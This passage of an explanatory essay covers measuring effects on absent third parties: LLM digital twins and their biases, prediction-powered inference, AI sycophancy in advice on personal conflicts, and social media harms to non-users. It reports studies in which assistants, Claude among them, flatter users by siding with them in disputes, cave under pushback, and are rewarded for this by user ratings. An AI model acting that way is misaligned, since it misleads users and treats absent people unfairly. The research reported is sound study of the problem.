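An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points better than random answers, which get 63%. Using the full set of answers made predictions hardly more accurate than using demographic facts alone, though it did improve the correlation. The twins' average answer to a question was typically 0.35 standard deviations away from the human average. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as estimating the human average by asking ten people.

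The twins' answers were distorted in five ways. They varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins relied on stereotypes, so a person's twin answered more like a model given only that person's demographic facts than like the person. They were less accurate for people with less education or income and for people with strong political views. They were too rational and too well informed. Their opinions also leaned in particular directions, including in favour of technology.

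That last bias matters most for estimating harm from AI. The twins' answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts' answers, and described targeted advertising as less intrusive. A company that used twins to predict whether outsiders mind its product would probably get too favourable a result.

### Right on average, wrong about who

A set of twins can correctly predict the average effect of a change without showing whom it affects. Suppose traffic on a street lowers life satisfaction by 2 points for 15 out of 100 residents, all of them night workers or light sleepers, and does not change it for the other 85. The average loss is 0.3 points. Twins that each lost 0.3 points would match that average, but nobody could use them to find the 15 affected residents.

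Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, compared people with their LLM digital twins in 12 psychology experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data. They subtracted the average for each person's experimental group from that person's answer, did the same for the twins, and correlated the results. The typical correlation was 0.028, so the twins' deviations were almost unrelated to the people's. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects decisions, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in twins, but the correlation was 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction.

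Those twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, so Wang and colleagues also tried newer models on an easier task, predicting how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. Knowing someone's party should help a lot. GPT-5.4 roughly halved GPT-4.1-mini's error on group averages but raised the correlation for individuals only from 0.19 to 0.22. Qwen3.8 was better than Qwen3.5 on averages and slightly worse on individuals. Peng and colleagues got no better results overall when they replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

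Other tests of 2026 models have had mixed results. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that twins running on DeepSeek V4-Flash showed 11 of 16 reasoning biases and related effects that people show, whereas five other models showed between 5 and 7. But across the models tested on those tasks, most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30. On personality questions, it mattered most whether the prompt contained psychologically relevant answers, and a well-chosen subset of answers did nearly as well as the full set. Better models may predict people much more accurately, though people's own inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction can be.

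Predicting who is affected often means knowing which circumstances go together, such as night work, thin windows and too little money to move. The synthetic flu survey answers in *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models* (Marciaga, Pham and colleagues, 2026) generally had realistic proportions of each belief and behaviour, but less realistic combinations of them.

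A more basic obstacle for third parties is that building a twin of this kind requires hours of answers from the person, and a company has none from someone who has never dealt with it. It could instead use demographic facts, which gave a correlation of 0.145 in the study by Peng and colleagues, or gather the person's messages and posts.

Medical ethicists are debating that last idea for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* argues for it, noting that relatives often predict patients' wishes inaccurately and find the task very stressful. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the patient's messages contain a relevant wish, doctors can simply read it. If they don't, the model has to rely on what similar people want, even though its answer sounds specific to the patient.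 The objection seems right if there is no such wish. If there is one, a model could still help by finding it among thousands of messages, provided that it shows doctors the message itself and not only a conclusion.

### Correcting predictions with a small survey

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a model's predictions without assuming they are accurate. A team has the model predict a score for everyone, surveys a small random sample, and uses the sample to measure how wrong the predictions are.

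Suppose a new routing system affects 20,000 residents, and a model predicts that their life satisfaction averages 6.8. Researchers survey 200 of them at random. The model predicted an average of 6.9 for these 200, but they report an average of 6.4, which is 0.5 lower. Subtracting 0.5 from the 6.8 predicted for all 20,000 gives an estimate of 6.3.

The general formula lets the team choose how much weight to give the model:

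$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_n+\lambda\,(\bar P_N-\bar P_n).$$

Here $\bar Y_n$ is the average answer in the survey (6.4), $\bar P_N$ is the average prediction for all $N$ residents (6.8), and $\bar P_n$ is the average prediction for the $n$ people in the survey (6.9). If the weight $\lambda$ is 1, the estimate is 6.3, as above. If $\lambda$ is 0, the team ignores the model and reports the survey average, 6.4.

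The part in brackets corrects for chance differences between the sample and the population. The model predicts slightly higher scores for these 200 people than for residents in general, so perhaps the sample happens to contain too many contented people. The correction makes the estimate more precise if the model's predictions correlate well with people's actual scores, but otherwise it just adds noise.

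The best weight therefore depends on $\rho$, the correlation between predictions and real answers. Let $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_P$ be the standard deviations of the answers and the predictions. Then

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\rho\,\sigma_Y}{\sigma_P\,(1+n/N)},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}\right).$$

A survey without a model has a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n$. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, using the model with the best weight is therefore as good as surveying

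$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

people. The table shows this effective sample size for the survey of 200, assuming that the predictions vary as much as the answers do.

| Correlation | Best weight | Estimate | Effective sample, best weight | Effective sample, weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 0.14 | 6.39 | 204 | 117 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.38 | 208 | 125 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 6.37 | 220 | 143 |
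| 0.7 | 0.7 | 6.33 | 392 | 333 |

At a correlation of 0.7, the model makes the survey nearly as precise as one twice its size. At 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, it saves the team eight interviews. Giving such a model's predictions full weight would be worse than not using it, because a survey of 200 would become only as precise as one of 125. Twins' answers usually vary less than people's, so full weight does less damage than the table suggests.

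The formula also gives the correlation a team needs to replace part of its survey. The correlation must be above $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32, to replace a tenth of the interviews, and above 0.71 to replace half. Wang and colleagues tried to replace a tenth in their 12 experiments, repeating each test 500 times at the full sample size. The replacement never worked, because the highest correlation was 0.26.

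### If the surveyed people differ from the absent ones

The method assumes that the model makes the same average error for the people in the survey as for everyone else. Random sampling makes this roughly true. But a team studying third parties often can't draw a random sample, because some of these people are hard to find or don't answer.

Suppose 5,000 of the 20,000 residents never respond to surveys, perhaps because they work nights or don't speak the language. The model's predictions are 0.5 too high for the 15,000 who do respond and 1.5 too high for the 5,000 who don't. The average error is then 0.75, so the true average is 6.05. The team, which sees only the error of 0.5, still reports 6.3. With a weight of 1, its estimate is too high by

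$$\underbrace{E[Y-P\mid\text{surveyed}]}_{-0.5}-\underbrace{E[Y-P\mid\text{everyone}]}_{-0.75}=0.25.$$

Surveying 2,000 of the people who respond would not help. The margin of error would shrink, but around the wrong number.

Survey answers can correct a model's predictions for people who weren't surveyed, even if the two groups aren't equally happy, as long as the predictions fully reflect that difference. The evidence suggests the predictions often won't. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that errors differed between countries, and Peng and colleagues found larger errors for people with less education and income. A company that used its own users' answers to correct its predictions for non-users would run the same risk, because the model's errors might differ between those groups too.

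In their study of political parties, Wang and colleagues tried applying a correction from one group of Americans to another. With 500 human answers from the first group, the correction moved GPT-4.1-mini's estimate for the second group from 47 points away from the first group's real result to within 3.5 points. Llama 4 Scout's estimate stayed about 29 points away. Nobody had asked the second group these questions, so only a survey of that group could show which estimate was closer to the truth for them.

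A team can reduce the problem by sampling from a list of addresses instead of accounts, and by visiting some of the people who didn't reply. If the predictions are less accurate for those people, the team should estimate their welfare separately. The team also needs to check that its respondents are human. Wang and colleagues warn that AI agents can now pass common attention checks in online surveys. If agents answered the survey, the team would be correcting one model's predictions with another model's answers.

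### When a guess is good enough

A model's guess is good enough when a typical error would not change the decision. If twins' averages are typically off by 0.35 standard deviations and life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, the typical error is 0.7 points. A team may not need a survey if a change would still be worth making with residents 0.7 points worse off than the model predicts. Models can also help the team draft survey questions and decide which groups to ask first, where a mistake does little harm. These uses are safest for populations that appear often in the models' training text.

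A survey is necessary when the decision depends on smaller differences, or when the affected people are poor, very unhappy or from countries that models have little data on. It is also necessary to find out what people think of a technology, because the twins' answers are biased in its favour. The survey may have to be large. A team would need about 700 people on streets with the extra traffic and 700 on similar streets without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.3 points. Few teams will do this for every change of route, so most will have to use figures from published studies of noise and sleep.

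Prediction-powered inference improves estimates for groups but not for any one person in them. In the study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, the best language models' predictions of an individual's score were off by 1.57 points on average. That error is about five times the loss assumed for the nurse, so somebody should ask her if her case could decide the route.

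## Judging a conflict from one person's account

People often ask an assistant about a quarrel with a partner, a colleague or a parent. The assistant can't ask the other person what happened, so it has only the user's account. The user chooses which facts to include, and only the user rates the answer.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. One common form was agreeing that the other person was at fault when Claude had only the user's account.

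### How much one side of a story proves

A story that makes its teller look good is weak evidence, because people who behaved badly usually tell one too. Suppose 95% of people who were in the right give an account that favours them, and so do 80% of people who were in the wrong. If the two groups are equally common, the chance that someone with a favourable account was in the right is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.95}{0.5\times 0.95+0.5\times 0.80}\approx 0.54.$$

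Hearing the account should therefore raise the assistant's estimate only from 50% to 54%. An admission is much stronger evidence, because with the same numbers, someone whose own account makes them look bad was in the wrong 80% of the time.

Extra detail from the same person adds little evidence unless someone in the wrong would probably have left it out. But Anthropic found that large amounts of one-sided detail made Claude more sycophantic, as did pushback. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of the others, and users pushed back most often in conversations about relationships. Even a neutral follow-up may have some effect. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a small study of romantic advice, found that two models accepted more of the user's premises after a question such as "Are you sure?"

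Anthropic wrote practice conversations based on these patterns and used them in training. It tested newer models by having them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Much else had changed between the two models, so the company can't say how much of the improvement came from the practice conversations.

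### What agreement does to the other person

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how an assistant's verdict affects the way users treat people they have quarrelled with. The material came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which readers had blamed the poster. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

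For the two hypothetical experiments, the researchers chose four such disputes in which GPT-4o had cleared the author. Participants imagined being the author and read either GPT-4o's reply or a version rewritten to say that the author was in the wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person. After that, they rated how right they had been and how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. In one experiment, half of the participants read a warmer version of the reply, and in the other, the researchers told half of them that a human had written it. Neither change made a significant difference to these ratings.

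In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn chat with a chatbot. According to the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one of the two chatbots was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right, after agreement | Willingness to repair, after agreement |
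|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Hypothetical dispute, human or AI label | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The live result is the most realistic and the smallest, at about half a point on a seven-point scale. It is probably small because people already had settled views about a quarrel they had lived through.

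One possible reason for the effect is that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. In their messages to the other person, half of the participants who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

These experiments compare agreement with criticism, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from each. Criticism may have made people more willing to apologise while agreement had very little effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the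 neutral chatbot. This is a good reason to doubt that the whole 28% comes from agreement. But Ibrahim and colleagues measured a different outcome, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so an assistant that avoids giving a verdict may still leave users feeling that they were in the right.

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, users rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher and were 13% more willing to come back. A company that learns from such ratings would train its assistant to take the user's side.

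Agreement may also have slower effects on friends and family. In their main study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations about things like ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. Afterwards, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to people close to them. But they spent no less time with others, and the differences were small.

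All of these results come from the users. No one asked the friend, the parent or the flatmate whether they received an apology or whether it helped. Willingness to repair is a proxy for the other person's welfare, and probably a reasonable one in minor disputes.

### Hearing the same conflict from both sides

A model may disagree with Reddit's readers because it has different standards, not because it is sycophantic. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the model each side of the same dispute in a separate conversation. For example, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner, and in another conversation the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A model with consistent standards, whatever they are, should not tell each of them that only the other was wrong.

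The benchmark contains 1,591 such pairs. One half of each pair is a real post whose author Reddit's readers had cleared. GPT-4o wrote the other half, from the point of view of the person at fault. The model being tested must answer either "not in the wrong" or "in the wrong". Let $s(p)$ be 1 if it clears the author of post $p$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p'$ be the same conflict told from the other side. The score is the share of pairs in which the model clears both:

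$$S=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}s(p)\,s(p').$$

The rate averaged 48% across 11 models, ranging from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B.

A model can score low and still be a bad adviser. One that blamed every user would score zero, even though half of the users in this test had done nothing wrong according to Reddit. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, also found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Excluding those posts lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, so poor rewriting explains part of the problem but not most of it.

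Newer models still fail the test, and their scores depend on how people access them. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran 1,000 of the pairs through four companies' consumer apps and through their APIs, which software developers use to connect to the models. ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both sides 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides for 43% of pairs in the app and 82% through the API. Companies often add instructions to their apps, which may explain the differences, but Klem and Peters could not identify the cause. A developer who wants to know how absent people fare should test the same product that users open.

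### Retelling the story in the third person

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested whether a model's verdict changes when the person in the story is no longer the one asking. They compared each model's answer to a first-person Reddit post with its answer to a neutral third-person version of the same events. If $m$ is the share of cases in which the third-person version draws more blame, and $e$ is the share in which the blame stays the same, the score is

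$$m+\tfrac{1}{2}e.$$

A score of 0.5 means the model doesn't lean towards the user overall. If the model assigns more blame in the third person in 10% of cases, the same in 84% and less in 6%, the score is 0.52. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

This is good news, but those models may still treat absent people unfairly. A third-person version still lacks whatever the user left out, and it keeps much of the user's emphasis unless the rewriter is careful. Results from the two-sided test suggest that these omissions and emphasis matter a lot. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote both halves of each pair in the third person, GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of cases, down from 40%. The rate for Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. These older models seem to have favoured the person whose side of the story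 they were given, whether or not that person was the user.

Isley and colleagues also distinguished kindness from taking the user's side. Several measures of sycophancy count warm phrases such as "I can see why you were upset", so a kind reply can score badly even if it plainly tells the user they were wrong. *FIGS* (2026) raises the same objection to ELEPHANT's measures of single replies, and describes its two-sided test as more direct. Isley and colleagues surveyed 200 people, who preferred critical replies that showed more understanding of the user and thought the user would be more likely to listen to them.

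Asking a model to be more understanding can change its verdict. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models answered first and then reworded their answers without changing the conclusion, their scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50. An assistant should therefore reach its conclusion before choosing its wording.

### A procedure for one-sided accounts

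These findings suggest a way to handle a conflict when the other person can't answer:

1. Separate what the user saw or heard from what the user concludes about it.
2. State what the other person might say, and label it as a guess.
3. Retell the conflict from that person's side, keeping every reported fact and inventing none.
4. Judge the two versions in separate conversations, and keep only the conclusions that hold in both.
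5. Say what cannot be known from one account, and ask about any missing fact that could change the advice.
6. Choose a kind way of putting it.

None of the studies tested all six steps together, but some of the steps have support. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to generate two opposite perspectives, it accepted fewer of the user's premises. On posts by people at fault, its acceptance rate fell from 34 percentage points above the human rate to 16 points above it. The third step needs checking because an automatic retelling can easily drop an important detail, as Wang's audit shows.

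Suppose the painter finds out that her brother has been buying her work. He tells an assistant that he spent £6,000 to help her, that she shouted at him in front of their parents, and that she has ignored his calls for two weeks. He calls her ungrateful, says she is punishing him, and asks whether he'd be wrong to tell her he will never help her again.

| What the brother says | Fact or interpretation | What his sister might say |
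|---|---|---|
| He secretly spent £6,000 on her paintings | Reported fact | "I thought strangers liked my work." |
| She shouted at him in front of their parents | Reported fact | "I had only just found out." |
| She has ignored his calls for two weeks | Reported fact | "I'm not ready to talk." |
| She is ungrateful | Interpretation | "I never asked for his money." |
| She is punishing him | Interpretation | "I don't know what else he has lied about." |

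The retelling contains only the reported facts. A painter learns that her brother has secretly been buying her pictures, shouts at him in front of their parents, and stops taking his calls. She asks whether she is in the wrong.

If the assistant finds him blameless when it hears his version and her blameless when it hears hers, it should discard both verdicts, because they depend on who is talking. It can still conclude that he deceived her about something important, because he admits it, and that kind of admission deserves weight. Both versions support an apology for the deception, but they don't show that she is ungrateful.

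The assistant should then ask her brother whether she had ever said how she felt about taking money from family, and whether she had made any decisions because of the sales. As before, she had never wanted her family's charity, and she had given up a teaching job because of the sales. He mentioned neither fact, perhaps because he didn't realise they mattered. The questions might bring out these facts, which no amount of retelling would have revealed.

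The reply could leave out the table and tell him that being shut out must hurt, that he owes her an apology for the secrecy whatever he intended, and that he should hold off on telling her he'll never help her again until he knows how the secret affected her.

The assistant should treat the entries in the right-hand column as guesses. Even relatives predict a patient's wishes correctly only about two-thirds of the time, and the assistant has never met the sister. The procedure also takes effort, so it makes most sense when the answer could lead the user to end a relationship, accuse someone or cut off support. It isn't needed when someone just wants to complain about a colleague's loud phone calls.

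### When the user may be the victim

An assistant can also be too fair to the absent person. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the ELEPHANT paper, describes a user whose partner had started vaping, seemed to lie about everything and had stolen the user's medication. A human adviser told the user to end the relationship. GPT-4o recommended "open communication" and encouraging the partner to get professional help.

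The research on one-sided accounts provides little evidence about abuse. For the live chats, Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing people, and Isley and colleagues left abuse out of their survey. A finding that agreeing with people makes them less willing to apologise does not mean that someone whose partner hits them should apologise.

Parts of the procedure could do harm when the user is being abused. An abuser's side of the story can sound reasonable, especially when a language model writes it, and reading it may convince a frightened user that the abuse was their own fault. The user's admissions are also less informative, because people who have been abused often blame themselves. A user who writes "I know I provoked him" may only be repeating what he has told her.

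None of these studies provides a tested list of warning signs, but the following should change the approach:

- The user is afraid of how the other person will react, for instance to a disagreement or an attempt to leave.
- The other person has been violent, has forced the user into sex, or has threatened to harm the user, a child, a pet or themselves.
- The other person controls the user's money, phone, medication, documents or contact with friends.
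- The other person follows the user or constantly checks where they are.
- The user is a child, or depends on the other person for care, housing or the right to stay in the country.

When any of these appears, the assistant should stop arguing the other person's side. It shouldn't suggest an apology, a frank talk or couples counselling, any of which could put a victim in more danger. It should ask whether the user is safe now, explain how to reach emergency help or a specialist abuse service, and mention that the other person might be able to read the conversation.

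The assistant doesn't need to be sure that abuse has happened before doing this. Let $p$ be the chance that it has, $H$ the harm of treating abuse as an ordinary quarrel, and $C$ the cost of giving safety advice in what really is an ordinary quarrel. Safety advice is the better choice if

$$pH>(1-p)C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{C+H}.$$

If missing abuse is 20 times as bad as switching approaches needlessly, the assistant should switch once the chance of abuse exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%.

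That low threshold applies only to steps that protect the user and would do little harm to an innocent partner, such as sharing a helpline number or planning somewhere to stay. Helping the user publish an accusation or get someone fired could do serious damage if the account is false, so it requires much stronger evidence. Abusers sometimes present themselves as victims. If a user who describes a cruel partner asks for help reading her messages, tracking her phone or finding her new address, the assistant should refuse and offer help that doesn't involve reaching her.

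## Measuring what social media platforms do to people who do not use them

The brother could describe the one absent person the chatbot had to consider, but a social media platform affects many people whom its users may never mention. Researchers have measured two kinds of harm to these people, exclusion and injury, using very different methods.

Non-users are excluded when social life moves onto a platform. If everyone else on a course makes plans and shares jokes on TikTok, a student who stays off it misses both. Users can also injure non-users by attacking them. In a German town, some of the people who complain about refugees on a Facebook page may break the windows of a refugee who has never seen the page.

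The student can end her exclusion by opening an account, even if that may make her worse off in other ways, but joining Facebook would not protect the refugee. The student can also describe how being left out affects her, whereas the refugee usually can't know whether a Facebook post contributed to the attack. Researchers can therefore study exclusion by asking people about it, but they have to look for injury in crime records.

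### What students would pay for everyone to quit

For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues surveyed American college students in the summer of 2023, using money to measure exclusion. Their main results come from 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users, 336 students who had not used TikTok in the past month and 25 who were not active on Instagram.

The researchers first asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else at their university stayed. Each student faced a series of choices, such as quitting for $100 or keeping the account, and the amount rose or fell until the researchers knew her minimum to within $20. A computer would then make a random offer to one student at each university. If the offer was above her minimum, she would quit and receive the full offer. Otherwise she would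 keep her account and get nothing.

Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. It rewards honesty because a student's answer affects whether she gets a deal but not how much the deal pays. If she would accept $50 but says $80, she misses a $60 offer that she would have liked.

The students then named another price, assuming the researchers had also asked every other participant at their university to quit for money.

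Finally, the researchers asked each student to decide whether all participating students, herself included, would deactivate the app for four weeks. They promised to pay the others just enough to make up for their loss, so that she could think about her own interests. She first chose with no money at stake for herself. If she chose the shutdown, they offered her money to keep the app running, and the amounts she turned down showed how much the shutdown was worth to her. If she rejected the shutdown, they offered her money to accept it. Students who didn't use the app answered only this last set of questions, about other people's accounts.

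| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users would need, to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users would need, to quit if others had been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Users would give up, to have everyone quit | $24 | $6 |
| Non-users would give up, to have the users quit | $65 | $39 |

These averages come from the November 2024 manuscript, which Bursztyn and colleagues had revised for the journal. Their later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), repeats the three TikTok figures for users. Earlier accounts of the study gave $59 for quitting TikTok alone, $28 for having everyone quit TikTok, $10 for having everyone quit Instagram, and $67 for TikTok's non-users. The changes are small, and none turns a gain into a loss.

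The evidence against TikTok is stronger than the evidence against Instagram. With no money at stake, 60% of TikTok users chose to have everyone quit, compared with 46% of Instagram users. The median Instagram user would have wanted about $10 to accept a shutdown.

### Why the answer changes sign

A student can value her account at $55 and still wish that TikTok would go away, because the two answers compare her present life with different alternatives. Let $u(x,X)$ be how well off she is, in dollars, where $x$ is 1 if she uses the app and 0 if she doesn't, and $X$ is the share of other students who use it. Set $u(0,0)$, her position if nobody used it, at zero. The standard measure of what an app is worth compares using it with being the only one to leave:

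$$V_{\text{alone}}=u(1,X)-u(0,X).$$

Other people's use, $X$, is the same on both sides of the subtraction, so the student is imagining a world in which all her friends are still on TikTok. Bursztyn and colleagues prefer to compare using the app with a world in which nobody does:

$$V_{\text{all}}=u(1,X)-u(0,0)=u(1,X).$$

The difference between the two is the harm of being left out. For the average TikTok user,

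$$u(0,X)=V_{\text{all}}-V_{\text{alone}}=-24-55=-79.$$

Combining the averages in this way, and treating the second price as what TikTok is worth when hardly anyone else has it, gives a rough picture of all four situations:

| | She uses TikTok | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else uses it | −$24 | −$79 |
| Hardly anyone else uses it | +$39 | $0 |

She is better off using TikTok whatever the others do, by $55 in the top row and $39 in the bottom one. But if everyone uses it, they each end up at −$24 instead of the $0 they would have if nobody used it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap and compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people who each act in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An agreement to quit together might not last, because she would gain by going back once the others had left.

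Heavy use can be a poor guide to users' own welfare because people lack self-control, but a trap can also catch people who are neither impulsive nor mistaken. When users who wished Instagram or TikTok didn't exist were asked why they still used it, 76% of the Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users mentioned the fear of missing out. Another 33% of the TikTok users mentioned addiction, so self-control probably matters there too.

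The standard measure can also rise when a platform harms non-users. Suppose a platform hides event pages from people without accounts, which makes not having an account $10 worse and does nothing for members. Users would have to be paid $10 more to quit, so the app would appear more valuable. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles and so mark the sender as an outsider. A company that judged its product by what users would pay for it could mistake harm to non-users for an improvement.

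### How far to trust the student figures

The students who took part were not typical. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join a study that might ask them to quit, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. So the dislike is common even among people who wouldn't take part. But the averages can't represent all students, or parents, or older people who use social media to keep in touch with family.

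The campus shutdown was close to hypothetical. Bursztyn and colleagues said it would happen only if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university, but the survey company's panel included an average of only 7% of the undergraduates at the colleges in the sample. No shutdown took place, and they admit that their wording "may come close to the boundary of deception". Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of a shutdown at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely were no less keen on a shutdown, which suggests that the result was not caused by students doubting it would happen.

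A month's shutdown is also different from abolition. Although 60% of TikTok users chose the shutdown, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Perhaps many would enjoy a month without the app but would miss it if it disappeared for good. Instagram showed the opposite pattern, with 46% choosing the shutdown and 57% preferring a world without the app, so which app more of its users would rather lose depends on the question.

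Some students' answers may reflect a dislike of technology companies or of seeing other people on their phones. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with navigation apps. The average user still wanted to be paid to accept everyone on campus losing the apps, so the questions don't automatically produce a negative value. However, these students probably weren't thinking of people who live on quiet streets where the apps send traffic. The value also fell between the first question and the last, which suggests that a general dislike of such products explains part of the drop for social media too.

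This check can't be applied to non-users, because 99.8% of the students used a navigation app. The $65 that non-users would give up to have others leave TikTok may therefore reflect much more than the harm of being left out. People who think TikTok is bad for the world are more likely to stay off it and to pay to get rid of it. The figure is good evidence that non-users would welcome others leaving, but weaker evidence that TikTok costs each of them $65 a month.

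The estimated combined loss also depends on who was in the sample. The 2026 summary reports a loss of $43 per student, including non-users. Only about a third of the students who started the survey didn't use TikTok, but non-users made up nearly half of the final sample because only users had to agree to a possible deactivation. Weighting the two groups by their original shares gives about $38. The Instagram sample had 25 non-users, too few for a reliable estimate.

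### Facebook posts and attacks on refugees

Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, looked for a connection between Facebook posts and crimes against refugees in Germany, where around a million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016. A payment experiment would make little sense for people who are attacked, because what a refugee could pay to be safe depends mostly on how much money she has, and she can't say how much of the danger comes from Facebook.

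Müller and Schwarz's 2019 draft covers 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in the 111 weeks from January 2015 to February 2017. Two-thirds were property damage at refugees' homes, and there were 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. There were more attacks in weeks with more posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party with more followers there than any other German party.

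That proves little by itself. Attacks may have prompted the posts, or the same news may have prompted both. To get further, the researchers compared places. They found the home towns of 39,632 people who had posted, commented or clicked "like" on the AfD page, and asked whether attacks rose more in places with many of these people when posts about refugees increased nationally. In simplified form, they estimated

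$$y_{mt}=\beta\,(A_m\times P_t)+\mu_m+\tau_t+\text{controls}+\text{error},$$

where $y_{mt}$ is the number of attacks per refugee in municipality $m$ in week $t$, $A_m$ is the number of AfD page users per head, and $P_t$ is the number of posts about refugees in the whole country. The term $\mu_m$ absorbs anything permanent about a place, such as a long history of far-right violence. The term $\tau_t$ absorbs anything that affects the whole country in one week, such as a terrible news story. That leaves $\beta$, which shows whether attacks respond more strongly to national anger where more people use the page.

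Between a quiet week and an angry one, attacks rose more in places with many users of the AfD's Facebook page than in places with few, and the extra rise was about 35% of the average rate of attacks. Places with many AfD voters showed no such pattern once the analysis accounted for page users. But people active on the page may be the party's angriest supporters, and they might have reacted to the same news without Facebook.

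### What happened when the internet failed

Müller and Schwarz used outages to test this. Facebook had eight major outages during the period, and they also identified 313 cases of a German municipality having a severe internet outage in a particular week. An outage in one town doesn't change how angry the country is or who lives in the town. If Facebook only reflected local anger, attacks should have continued as usual when people couldn't reach it.

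The draft reports that during local internet outages, attacks were lower by about 70% of the average rate, and the link between national posts and local attacks disappeared. National Facebook outages also removed the extra rise in attacks in places with many page users. The Facebook outages are cleaner evidence because the rest of the internet still worked, but there were only eight, and each affected the whole country at once.

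Müller and Schwarz tested whether the result for local outages was due to chance by repeating the analysis on 500 sets of 313 fake outages. About 97% of the fake sets gave a weaker result than the real one. But the real result depends on very few attacks. The data contain about 0.0067 attacks per municipality per week, so at the average rate, 313 municipality-weeks would have about two attacks in total. An outage study of this size can suggest that Facebook affects the number of attacks, but the 70% figure is too uncertain to use to estimate how many it causes.

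An earlier draft became famous in August 2018, when the New York Times reported that attacks on refugees rose by about 50% where Facebook use was one standard deviation above average. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* immediately pointed out that the paper had not been peer reviewed and doubted that it could support such bold claims. The most detailed criticism was Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018), in which the economist Tyler Cowen drew partly on the technology analyst Ben Thompson.

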